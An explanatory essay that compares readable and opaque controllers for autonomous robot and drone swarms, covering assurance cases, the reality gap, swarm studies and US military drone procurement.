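# Performance versus assurability in the choice of controllers for autonomous swarms

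## Robot swarms and the choice of controller

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that carry out one task together without a central computer directing each robot's moves. Each robot chooses its next action using only what it senses nearby and the signals it exchanges with robots close to it. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos et al., 2023) describes a swarm as a highly redundant group that needs neither centralised control nor external infrastructure. Redundant means that any robot can do the work of any other, so the loss of a few does not stop the task, and more robots can join without a redesign. A person can still give a swarm its task and call it off, but nobody steers the robots one by one. A light show in which hundreds of drones fly routes that a ground computer worked out beforehand is therefore not a swarm in this sense.

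The controller is the software on each robot that turns sensor readings into actions. On the small wheeled laboratory robots that Kegeleirs and colleagues used, it receives five readings ten times a second: the closeness of obstacles, the direction of light, the colour of the floor, the number of neighbouring robots and the direction in which they lie. It sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. Usually every robot in the swarm runs a copy of the same controller. The choice of controller matters because some kinds are much easier for a person to read than others.

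### Three kinds of controller

Suppose a few such robots have to gather in company on black spots painted on a floor.

A finite-state machine is a set of behaviours, called states, with rules for switching between them. The robot is in exactly one state at a time. Two states, Wander and Stay, are enough for the gathering task. A robot in Wander switches to Stay when the floor beneath it is black. A robot in Stay with no neighbour nearby switches back to Wander with a probability of one in a hundred at each reading. At ten readings a second, a lone robot waits ten seconds on average before leaving, and a robot with a neighbour stays where it is. These rules are easy to understand, but they allow four robots to settle as two pairs on different spots and stay apart permanently. Engineers call this kind of behaviour emergent, because it comes from the swarm as a whole and is not written in any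 single robot's rules.

A behaviour tree arranges similar logic as branches. A regular signal, the tick, enters at the top and travels down. The tips of the branches are conditions, which return success or failure, and actions, which carry out one small step of a behaviour and usually return "running". *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, an article in *PeerJ Computer Science*, uses a simple tree in which each branch pairs one condition with one action. For the gathering task, the first branch would pair "is the floor black?" with "wander". The tick reaches the condition first. If the condition fails, the tick passes to the action and the robot wanders one step further. Once the condition succeeds, later ticks go to the second branch, which pairs "alone, and the one-in-a-hundred chance has come up?" with "stay". When that condition succeeds too, the tree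 starts again from the first branch. The robot behaves as it did under the state machine, but an engineer can remove or move a branch without changing the connections between the others.

A neural network has no states and no branches. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple curve. A network with a single unit could set a gathering robot's forward speed, in centimetres per second, as

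speed = 10 × tanh(1.5 − 0.9g − 0.3n)

where g is 1 on black floor and 0 elsewhere, n is the number of neighbours nearby, and tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. On bare floor with nobody near, the robot drives at 9.1. Alone on a black spot it slows to 5.4, and with two neighbours on the spot it stops. A person can read this network as well, because it has only three numbers in it. Useful networks feed the outputs of many such units into further layers of units, and then the effect of any one weight depends on thousands of others. The file still contains every number, but nobody can look through it and say what the robot will do when a neighbour approaches from the left.

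A controller is inspectable if a competent person can read and follow its decision rules, and opaque if nobody can work out its rules by reading its contents. The distinction depends partly on size. Most readers could not follow a state machine with four hundred states, though anyone could follow the formula above. In practice, the state machines in the swarm literature are small. The *PeerJ Computer Science* article, for example, limits its machines to four states with at most four outgoing switches each.

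### How engineers make controllers

The oldest way to design a swarm's controller is by hand. An engineer writes the rules, runs the swarm, watches what goes wrong and changes a rule. The mission is defined for the whole swarm but the rules are for a single robot, and there is no general method for deriving the rules from the mission. Kegeleirs and colleagues call this trial and error costly and slow, and add that it doesn't guarantee results that are reproducible or that carry over to another robot. Two engineers given the same mission may well produce different controllers.

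Automatic design replaces trial and error with a search. An engineer defines a score for the mission, such as the number of robots on black floor after two minutes, and an algorithm looks for the controller that scores best, normally in simulation. In automatic modular design, the algorithm builds a modular controller from prewritten behaviours and conditions for switching between them. The AutoMoDe family of such methods includes Chocolate, which assembles state machines, and Maple, which assembles behaviour trees. Both use the same six behaviours and six conditions, which people wrote once with no particular mission in mind.

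The search itself can be crude. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* tested one that starts from a valid state machine and makes a single random change by adding a state, redirecting a switch, swapping one behaviour for another or altering a threshold. The algorithm keeps the change only if the score rises, then tries another. It stops at the first machine that no single change improves, which need not be the best one. Even so, it proved a viable way to design controllers, and the experiments gave no indication that the space of possible machines would hinder it. The resulting machine is of a kind that a person might have written, and a person can read it.

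Artificial evolution of a neural network, or neuroevolution, uses no prewritten parts or handwritten rules. The engineer typically fixes the size of the network, and an algorithm finds the weights. It starts with a population of random sets of weights, then scores each set in simulation, drops the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Swarms with evolved networks have moved together as a group, avoided holes, relayed communications from the air and synchronised their movements.

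Multi-agent reinforcement learning also adjusts the weights of a network, but it tries to credit particular actions, whereas evolution in its usual form needs only the total score of a run. The engineer defines a reward, for instance a point for each new patch of ground searched and a large penalty for a collision. The robots act in simulation, and after each batch of experience the algorithm shifts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Crediting actions is difficult with many robots because a shared reward does not show which robot earned it, and each robot's surroundings keep changing as the other robots' behaviour changes. A common remedy is to train with a second network that receives the readings of all the robots and estimates how well the group is doing. The deployed robots do not use this second network, and each acts on its local readings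 alone.

Controllers produced by evolution or training are called learned controllers, and most of them, but not all, are opaque. The *PeerJ Computer Science* article describes work by Jones and colleagues, who used artificial evolution to produce behaviour trees for a swarm of kilobots, which are very small and simple robots, on a foraging mission. The trees performed well and people could understand them. Duarte and colleagues combined evolution with human design: evolution produced simple behaviours, and a human designer joined them into a state machine. How a controller was produced therefore does not determine whether people can understand it, and most of the dispute about swarms is about whether they can.

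All the automatic methods rely on simulation, because thousands of trial runs with physical robots would take too long and damage too many of them. Controllers do worse on real robots because simulation differs from the real world, a difference called the reality gap. Real wheels slip, sensors return noise and radios drop messages, and a search algorithm favours whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's quirks. Networks seem to suffer more from this. In trials by Kegeleirs and colleagues, evolved networks typically failed to repeat on real robots what they had done in simulation, while the modular controllers still behaved satisfactorily. The swarms had only three robots each, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

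### A mission for comparing controllers

An invented mission makes the rival claims more concrete. Thirty small drones search for vehicles on the ground from within a box of airspace one kilometre square and 100 metres high. They fly at up to ten metres a second. No two drones may come within five metres of each other, which means keeping 435 pairs apart, and no drone may leave the box. In the basic version, the drones carry only cameras and report the position of each vehicle they find.

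Controller A is a state machine with six states.

| State | What the drone does | When it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Flies away from its nearest neighbours | To Sweep, once no drone is within 80 metres |
| Sweep | Flies straight lines at a height of 50 metres, camera down | To Inspect, when the camera software reports a vehicle |
| Inspect | Circles the vehicle and reports its position | To Sweep, after 20 seconds |
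| Avoid | Flies directly away from the nearest drone | To Sweep, once that drone is more than 20 metres off |
| Turn back | Flies towards the centre of the box | To Sweep, once it is 40 metres inside every side and the ceiling |
| Land | Returns to its launch point, inside the box, and lands | Never |

Three further rules apply in every state. A drone that detects another within 15 metres switches to Avoid. A drone within 20 metres of a side or the ceiling switches to Turn back. A drone with a low battery switches to Land. If more than one of these rules applies, Avoid comes first, then Turn back, then Land.

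Controller B is a neural network that does the same job. It takes 24 numbers as input: the drone's distance from the four sides and the ceiling, its velocity in three directions, the relative positions of the four nearest drones, three numbers from the camera software about any vehicle in view, and the battery level. These pass through two layers of 64 units, and the output is a velocity in three directions. The network has 5,955 weights (counting the constant added in each unit), which is small for modern machine learning. Its designers trained it by multi-agent reinforcement learning in simulation. No part of it corresponds to Avoid or Turn back.

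The argument for B is that a controller must be simple for a person to read it, and a simple controller will find fewer vehicles, or find them later, than the best network that training could produce. On this view, that shortfall leads to lost lives and battles in war, so a force that insists on readable software gives up effectiveness it needs.

The case for A starts from assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system will behave within stated limits. Nobody can read B's rules, and testing cannot provide enough evidence to make up for this. No authority can therefore properly certify that B will keep its distance and stay within its permitted area, and a swarm that cannot be certified in this way should not carry weapons or fly near people.

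### Why the choice is pressing

The United States is buying small armed drones in bulk. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes a two-year, $1.1 billion programme to field more than 200,000 lethal, AI-enabled drones by 2027. The department bought 30,000 drones after the first of four competitions. In the second, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone, and the department then planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to a September report (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). S2MARTS's call to manufacturers, *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), set that round's fixed prices at $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $4,500 for a long-range one, excluding the munition. A further competition for longer-range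 strike drones, potentially worth $500 million, was announced in November (Defense Daily, *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge To Drone Dominance Gauntlet*, 2026).

The same department is pushing towards one operator for many machines, though these are not yet purchases of swarms. The optional features that may set a product apart in the S2MARTS request include control of several drones by a single operator, up to "collaborative or swarm behaviors", and onboard logic that continues the mission after the command link is cut. A separate programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, seeks software through which one person directs a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* puts the prize competition behind it at up to $100 million. One person cannot fly a fleet by hand, so the onboard controllers must do more of the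 moment-to-moment flying as each operator takes on more machines. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force seeks 'rapidly deployable' drone swarms for base security*, reported that the Air Force also wants swarms of AI-controlled drones to guard its bases. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote in an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut".

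## What makes a controller assurable

Being readable, predictable and certifiable are different qualities in a controller, so anyone who argues from one to the next has to justify the step. People who prefer controller A, the six-state machine, like it because they can read its rules, but they often go on to claim that they can predict its behaviour, and then that an authority could certify it. The terms used in the debate make this mistake easier. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on military AI, uses the single word "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, though a controller can have some of these qualities and lack others.

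### Five properties

| Property | What it means | Who relies on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | A competent person can read the controller's decision rules and follow them | Designer, tester |
| Explainable | Someone can give the true reason for one particular decision | Accident investigator, lawyer |
| Predictable | Someone who knows the situation can say beforehand what the controller will do, to a stated precision | Commander, lawyer |
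| Verified | Someone has shown, by proof, analysis or test, that the controller has a stated property under stated conditions | Tester, certifying authority |
| Certified | An authority has formally accepted that the evidence meets a set standard for a stated use | Commander, lawyer |

Whether a controller is inspectable, explainable or predictable depends partly on who is examining it and what they know. People verify or certify a controller at a particular time, usually recording the result in a dated document, and a later change to the software can invalidate that result.

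Designers read rules to find mistakes that a good score hides. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated them less aggressively, and more of them might have died. A designer who could read the rule might well notice the problem.

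Testers cannot try every situation, so they have to infer what happens between the ones they tried. Such inferences need a sound model of what drives the system's decisions, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. The study gives the example of a self-driving car trained where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as at a kerb. The car may learn to look for the rise and pass every test, then drive off a cliff because there is no rise to detect. The study also reports that companies' proprietary claims have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

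A commander needs to know what the drones will do more than they need to read the rules. Porter and colleagues point out that a force can plan around behaviour that is bad but predictable, and that unexpectedly good behaviour damages a tester's confidence in the model as much as unexpectedly bad behaviour. With a swarm, the commander has to predict the behaviour of the group as well as of each drone. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2020) noted that emergent group behaviour affects how people can command military swarms.

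Military lawyers have to judge before an attack whether a weapon will distinguish military targets from civilians. On a podcast by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, the speakers argued that people keep meaningful control of an autonomous weapon only if they understand it well enough, because otherwise they cannot predict what it will do. Lawyers are also concerned with the reason behind a result. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, first asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

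An accident investigator works backwards from one event. Porter and colleagues say that diagnosing a decision requires at least a record of the inputs the system received, and ideally a record of its intermediate processing. With such a record, an investigator can trace controller A's switches one by one. For controller B, the investigator can feed the 24 recorded numbers back into the network with one neighbouring drone moved further off, and see whether B still swerves. If B flies straight on, the neighbour's position made the difference. This explanation is true but narrow, and finding it doesn't require interpreting the network's weights.

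Explanations are worth much less if nobody checks them in this way. Lipton describes a system in which one program played a game and another described its strategy in words. Researchers had trained the second program to match human players' explanations, so its account could sound plausible without describing the first program's actual decisions.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes predictability, meaning that a system does what people expect, from understandability, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons. Understandability roughly combines "inspectable" and "explainable" in the table above. The study also asks what level of each is appropriate in a given use of a weapon, and how anyone could assure it. In *Mystery Machines*, the press release for the study, UNIDIR said there was too little clarity about what part either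 quality plays in obeying existing law, and about how to measure and enforce a threshold. Holland Michel's later report on data problems makes the demand for predictability look harder to meet. In UNIDIR's announcement of that report, he said of autonomous systems that "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If he is right, nobody can foresee everything such a weapon will do, so a useful threshold has to specify which behaviour matters.

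### Hard cases

Lipton separates three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through its calculation in reasonable time, which is the sense closest to "inspectable". It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning, as Avoid and Turn back do in controller A. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single answer. Controller A would still be simulatable and decomposable if a random search had produced it, though it might then lack algorithmic transparency. Lipton was writing about models that make predictions and left reinforcement learning aside, but the distinctions apply to controllers with little difficulty.

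A decision tree for a drone is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each leaf is an order to the drone. If a tree with a million leaves is balanced, twenty questions are enough to reach any leaf, because doubling twenty times gives slightly more than a million. Anyone can trace a single decision in a few minutes. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a leaf would take about 2,800 hours, and the reader would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. The tree is therefore explainable but not usefully inspectable, which is why Lipton suggests that deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks. A speed limit would still be easy to verify, because a computer could go through every leaf and confirm that none orders more than ten metres a second.

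The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that large, complex algorithms can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively, even if they involve no machine learning.

A property of controller B can be proven even though the controller is opaque. Suppose its designers use tanh to keep each of the three outputs between −1 and 1, then multiply each by 5.77. The network can then command a speed of at most the square root of 3 × 5.77², or just under ten metres a second. This holds for every input and for any values of the 5,955 weights. The limit doesn't predict where the drone will go, and it applies only to the commanded speed, so a gust could still push the drone faster. Proving properties that depend on the weights, such as never steering towards a close neighbour, takes specialised software.

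Understanding a system, which Article 36's speakers treat as the way to keep predictability, is not always enough to make it predictable. Suppose a controller follows a random walk, in which each drone picks a random horizontal direction every second and flies one metre that way. The rule is simple, but nobody could say where a given drone will be in an hour. The spread of the whole swarm is easier to predict. The root mean square distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps, so after 3,600 steps in still air it is 60 metres, and about 98 drones in 100 will be within 120 metres of where they began. A drone that starts 500 metres from the nearest side of its permitted area also cannot leave in under 500 seconds. A commander can therefore predict rather well whether the drones will stay in the area, but not the path each one will take.

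Predictability does not make a weapon acceptable either. Porter and colleagues use the pressure mine as their example of a device whose decisions everyone understands. That understanding lets people infer that the mine cannot distinguish valid targets from invalid ones.

Human pilots are an awkward case for critics of opaque controllers. Lipton observes that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency; they explain their decisions afterwards, perhaps by a different process from the one that made them. Authorities license pilots anyway, so a supporter of controller B can fairly ask why a network should face a stricter standard. Work by Porter and colleagues suggests a reply. People have fairly strong models of how other people decide, which we call common sense, and it is risky to assume that those models hold for a machine. This explains why a network needs more evidence than a pilot,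 but it doesn't show that the evidence must come from reading the controller's rules.

### An assurance case for the box

Certifying authorities need a way to set out the evidence for their decisions. Safety engineering uses the assurance case, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in its intended setting. The argument breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims, until each is specific enough for a test, a calculation or a proof to support it. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. For example, an uncalibrated battery monitor is a defeater for the claim that a small drone's battery charge will last the flight.

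"The swarm never leaves the box" is too loose to serve as a top claim because it doesn't specify how long "never" lasts or whether one stray drone counts. A usable version would be that no drone's true position is ever outside the box during flights of up to twenty minutes in wind of up to five metres a second.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone knows its distance from every side and the ceiling to within 3 metres | Flight logs set against surveyed positions | Someone loads the wrong coordinates, or an enemy jams the satellite signal |
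| A drone that measures less than 20 metres switches to Turn back | A computer check of every state and switch | Another drone is within 15 metres, because Avoid takes priority |
| A drone that begins to turn back 20 metres out stops before it reaches the side | A braking calculation and flight trials | The wind is blowing outwards, or a motor fails |
| What holds for one drone holds for thirty | Flights with all thirty | The drones crowd together in a way that no trial included |

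The braking claim shows how a defeater works. Suppose a drone heads straight for a side of the box at ten metres a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at five metres per second squared. It covers 3 metres while reacting and 10 while braking. With 3 metres for position error, it uses 16 of its 20 metres. But if ten metres a second is its speed through the air, an outward wind of five raises its speed over the ground to fifteen. It then covers 4.5 metres while reacting and, if it brakes at the same rate, 22.5 while braking. With the position error, the total is 30 metres, which could put the drone ten metres outside the box.

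Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns large AI models, the team must either refute a defeater with evidence or sustain it and change the argument or the system. The top claim lacks support until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Here the wind defeater stands, so the designers could start the turn 35 metres out or narrow the claim to calm days. The defeater about Avoid also stands, because a drone that meets a neighbour near the edge may fly straight out of the box.

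The last row guards against the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Gohar and colleagues include this fallacy in their catalogue of defeaters, which is a useful checklist but has a small evidence base. A search of twenty years of literature found only six safety arguments from ten papers, because few real cases are public.

A completed assurance case can also look better than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) reports that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of assurance cases, and that people can manipulate even numerical confidence scores to give an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written rationale for each defeater, especially those the team dismisses, so that a reviewer can audit the reasoning. These rationales add work to a method that already takes a lot of time, as the Department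 of Defense concedes. The Department still recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems, including black-box components, but it also concedes that the overall confidence they justify is hard to assess.

Putting controller B into the same case leaves the position error, the braking distance and the wind unchanged. The row about Turn back changes most, because B has no list of switches to check. Its designers would need either a proof that covers every possible input or data from a great many flights. B also has no rule that puts Avoid first, but nobody can tell by inspecting B what it will do when a neighbour crowds it near the edge.

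A is easier to assure than B for the claim about the box, at least once someone has dealt with Avoid. Giving Turn back priority would do that, but it would weaken the claim that no two drones come within five metres of each other. B's tanh outputs make it as easy to assure as A for the claim that the controller never orders a speed above ten metres a second. A's readable rules help little with the claim that the drones circle only vehicles, because both controllers depend on the same camera software, which is now almost always a neural network. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that might halt a car at a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape.

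Porter and colleagues therefore want testing to establish where a system does better and where it does worse, rather than give a single verdict of adequate or inadequate. The amount of confidence justified also varies with the evidence. Ten clean flights justify some, a thousand justify more, and a proof justifies a great deal as long as its assumptions hold. An authority could reasonably use the same evidence to accept controller B for a camera flight over an empty range and refuse it for one over a town.

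## The argument that inspectable controllers cost effectiveness

The case for controller B, the neural network in the invented mission, rests on four premises about policies. A policy is a controller's mapping from sensor readings to actions.

1. Expressiveness: networks can represent better policies than small sets of readable rules can.
2. Training: the available training methods actually find those better policies.
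3. Transfer: the advantage survives the move from simulation to real robots.
4. Adversary: whatever advantage remains makes a difference in a fight.

A "better" controller can be one with a higher average score, a better worst case or better results on real drones. Suppose there are twenty vehicles in the search area and controller A finds sixteen on every flight. Controller B finds eighteen on 99 flights out of 100, but on the other flight two drones collide and it finds none. B has the higher average (17.8 against 16) but a much worse worst case. If both figures come from a simulator, results on real drones may also differ, and B might find only twelve. Most of the studies below report average scores, many of them only from simulation, and average simulated scores are the measure most favourable to networks.

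### What small rule sets cannot express

Controller A reacts to a close neighbour in one way, by flying the drone directly away once the distance drops below 15 metres. A neural network can turn the drone slightly at 30 metres and harder at 20, and it can adjust the turn for the drone's own speed and for other drones nearby. A table of rules can copy such a graded reaction only by dividing each input into steps. With ten steps per input, reacting to one input takes ten rules and reacting to two takes a hundred. The relative positions of the four nearest drones are twelve numbers, so reacting to all of them could take a trillion rules. Useful policies are nearly always smoother than this worst case, and a good decision tree makes fine divisions only where they matter. Still, because the number of rules can grow so quickly, small rule sets should do well with few inputs and struggle with many.

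A maze experiment shows how restricting a controller can slow a robot down. In *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen used evolved networks to steer an e-puck, a wheeled robot about seven centimetres across, through a maze where flashing lights indicated which way to turn at two later junctions. One group of networks drove the wheels directly, while the other could only choose among three preprogrammed behaviours: follow the wall, turn left and turn right. The preprogrammed turns rotated the robot 90 degrees on the spot. Networks that drove the wheels learned to cut corners and keep moving through the turn, so the robot sometimes finished sooner.

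Raw images are even harder to write rules for. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), each four-legged robot sensed its surroundings through one forward-facing depth camera. To write rules for comparison, the researchers had to divide the image by hand into angular slices and keep only the nearest distance in each slice, which discards most of the image.

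*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an older suggestion that neural networks often outperform other models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. On this view, decision trees can represent quite complex policies, but the right tree is hard to find. Cynthia Rudin's case against opaque models starts from a similar doubt about how much accuracy readable models give up. If the suggestion about training is right, the argument that inspectable controllers are less effective depends mostly on the premise that they are harder to train.

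### What training finds

The best policy in a larger space is always at least as good as the best in a smaller space inside it, but the larger space is harder to search. In the maze, direct control of the wheels allows every movement that the three behaviours allow and many more. This extra freedom made the task harder to learn. After thirty evolutionary runs of each kind, the networks that chose among behaviours solved the maze 87% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the networks that drove the wheels.

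The training method matters about as much as the network, so testing only one method can underestimate what a network can do. Zhang and colleagues trained navigation policies in two ways, using the same simulated surroundings and the same reward. The first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The second added a simplified physical model, which treats each robot as a moving point, to calculate how a small change in an action would change the result. The second method matched PPO's final score with 2% of the samples and then exceeded it. When the researchers sent five robots in a line through a narrow gap, PPO's policy performed poorly below a width of 0.8 metres, while the other still worked at half a metre. PPO's robots also failed to speed up when told to.

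Comparisons between learned swarms and rule-based ones mostly favour learning, though these comparisons are rarely fair to the rule-based swarms. In *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation*, Kannapiran, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025) simulated two swarms of thirty robots that had to spread out in a shared space without mixing. Their rule-based controller was a state machine with three states. A robot wandered until it met a robot of the other swarm, then stopped and served as a piece of wall, and moved off again when a timer ran out. In the hybrid version, a deep Q-network chose among four similar behaviours. It estimated the value of each from the distance, direction and swarm membership of the seven nearest robots, and took the highest.

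The researchers measured mixing as the overlap between the areas that the two swarms occupied, as a percentage of their combined area. When the robots started at random positions, the hybrid had 40–50% less mixing than the state machine within the first 300 steps. When the swarms started at opposite edges, both controllers kept them apart, but the hybrid settled in fewer than 250 steps, compared with 400 to 500 for the state machine. The study repeated most of its conditions a hundred times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the 40–50% figure comes from one of five starting arrangements, early in the run. The researchers also trained the hybrid's network on the same coverage and mixing measures they later used to compare the controllers, while they wrote the state machine by hand. Tuning the state machine's timers and thresholds on those measures might have narrowed the gap.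 The hybrid's advantage may therefore come partly from tuning, and not only from the difference between a learned controller and a readable one.

The hybrid retains only part of the interpretability of finite-state logic that the paper claims for it. A person can name the behaviour a robot is in, which helps a tester, but the rule for leaving that behaviour is inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their learned policy with rule-based controllers. One was a classic flocking controller with an added pull towards the goal and push away from obstacles, and another was the controller that read the depth picture in slices. When three robots went through a passage with a corner, the flocking robots lost clearance more often, the robots using slices took cautious detours, and the learned policy gave smoother paths and steadier distances. This comparison is an illustration from a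 few trajectories. The study's large trials, with up to 512 simulated robots in a maze and fewer than 3% of them failing, compared the policy with other learned policies, not with rules.

The best-known evidence for neural-network controllers comes from flight. In August 2020, a learned agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in the AlphaDogfight trials, organised by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The fights were in a simulator, and the agent received exact information about its opponent's position. In 2023, Swift, a physical racing drone from the University of Zurich that flew using its own camera, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Most of its losses came from collisions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, using a network that sent commands directly to the motors.

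These are strong results, but human pilots are the wrong comparison for the argument about inspectable software. Another Zurich experiment made a more relevant comparison, between a learned racing policy and optimal control, the engineering method of planning a path and then tracking it. The learned policy was faster. The researchers attributed this to its being trained to get through the gates quickly, whereas the conventional method had to follow a path planned beforehand. All of these experiments involved single-vehicle racing, so they did not test cooperation between vehicles.

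### What survives on real robots

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) in Brussels tested the transfer premise directly for swarms in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*. They gave twenty e-pucks five missions in an arena of about five square metres.

| Mission | What the swarm must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Time robots spend in the area that holds the majority |
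| Homing | End up on a black area across the arena | Robots there after two minutes |
| Foraging | Travel between black food spots and a white nest | Round trips in three minutes |
| Shelter | Gather in a space with walls on three sides | Time robots spend inside |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Crossings the right way minus crossings the wrong way |

The team tested nine ways of evolving a neural network. Eight were variants of three advanced algorithms, and the ninth, EvoStick, was deliberately simple. For comparison, the team also tested Chocolate, the AutoMoDe method that assembles state machines, and a random walk that involved no design. Each design method used the same simulator and had 200,000 simulated runs to produce a controller. The team repeated this ten times per mission, producing 450 networks and 50 state machines, and then ran these controllers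 on the robots unchanged.

In simulation, the networks performed about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, every method that used the simulator lost performance, but the networks lost far more. They did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than robots driving at random. The advanced algorithms had no useful advantage over EvoStick in either setting. Friction caused part of the drop, because simulated robots slid along walls and past each other while real ones got stuck and clustered. Real e-pucks also differ slightly from one another in their sensors and wheels, so the orderly circling that the networks had learned in simulation broke up.

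The result agrees with earlier AutoMoDe experiments from the same laboratory. Chocolate's predecessor, Vanilla, also assembled state machines. It beat EvoStick on five missions with real robots but did not beat human designers. Chocolate used the same modules with a stronger search algorithm and beat the human designers. The preliminary trials by Kegeleirs and colleagues also agree with the result.

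### Why a restricted controller can transfer better

Hasselmann and colleagues explain the result through the bias-variance trade-off from machine learning. Bias is error from restricting the set of possible controllers, which may exclude the best one. Variance is error from fitting quirks of the training data, in this case quirks of the simulator. Chocolate can only combine twelve prewritten modules, so it has more bias but few ways to exploit those quirks. A network can learn to slide along a wall because sliding works well in simulation.

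A small model shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose a search tries n controllers and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Each simulated score is the controller's real score plus an error due to quirks. Real scores vary around the same average in every class with standard deviation ρ, and the errors have standard deviation σ. If both follow the bell curve and are independent, then

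expected real score of the winner = m × ρ² / √(ρ² + σ²)

in points above the average, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million. Let ρ be 10 and let the errors be larger for networks, because networks can react to details that the modules ignore.

| Search | Controllers tried | σ | Winner in simulation | Winner in reality |
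|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 1,000 | 3 | 34 | 31 |
| Network | 1,000,000 | 20 | 109 | 22 |
| Network, fewer quirks to exploit | 1,000,000 | 5 | 54 | 44 |

The network in the second row scores three times as high as the modular controller in simulation but performs worse in reality. In the third row, the same network search uses a simulator with fewer exploitable quirks, and the network wins in reality too. The numbers are invented and no real search draws controllers at random, but the example shows the source of the disagreement. Whether the larger class of controllers wins depends on how much the search exploits the simulator's quirks.

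The random walk's performance supports the bias-variance account. No search had tuned the random walk, so it could not have been fitted to the simulator's quirks, and it did about as well on real robots as in simulation. This suggests that the simulator was reasonably faithful and that the problem was in the search.

However, besides the number of possible controllers, Chocolate differs from the networks in that its behaviours, such as moving towards light, are a step removed from raw wheel speeds. Two other experiments suggest that this extra level of abstraction matters more than readability.

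Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved two networks that each had to bring three small quadcopters into a triangle with unequal sides. One network set the speeds of the rotors. The other set a desired velocity and left a conventional control loop to achieve it. Both worked in simulation, but only the second worked on the real aircraft. Both controllers were networks, so readability cannot explain the difference. In the maze experiment, the five best networks that chose among behaviours solved 98% of simulated trials and 95% of real ones. The five best that drove the wheels averaged 79% in simulation and 81% in reality, though one fell from 79% to 56%. The experiment used a single robot and 16 real trials per controller.

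Restricting what a controller can command therefore seems to help it cross the reality gap, and a designer can restrict an opaque network in this way too. Controller B in the invented mission already commands velocities and leaves the motors to conventional software, so it is the type of controller that did better in the quadcopter result.

### Newer training and the reality gap

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass, sensor noise and delay, between training runs so that exploiting one set of quirks does not work every time. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists it among the most common methods and says that it can reduce every kind of reality gap. In the model above, it would move a network from the second row towards the third.

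The Brussels team had already used a mild form of randomisation, adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting positions in all its methods. But its simulated robots were identical, unlike the real ones, and varying them would have addressed one of the two faults the team diagnosed. Scheper and de Croon did vary the constants of their flight model, by up to 5% for each vehicle, and the rotor-level network still failed. Engineers now often vary simulation settings much more widely, and neither experiment shows what that would achieve.

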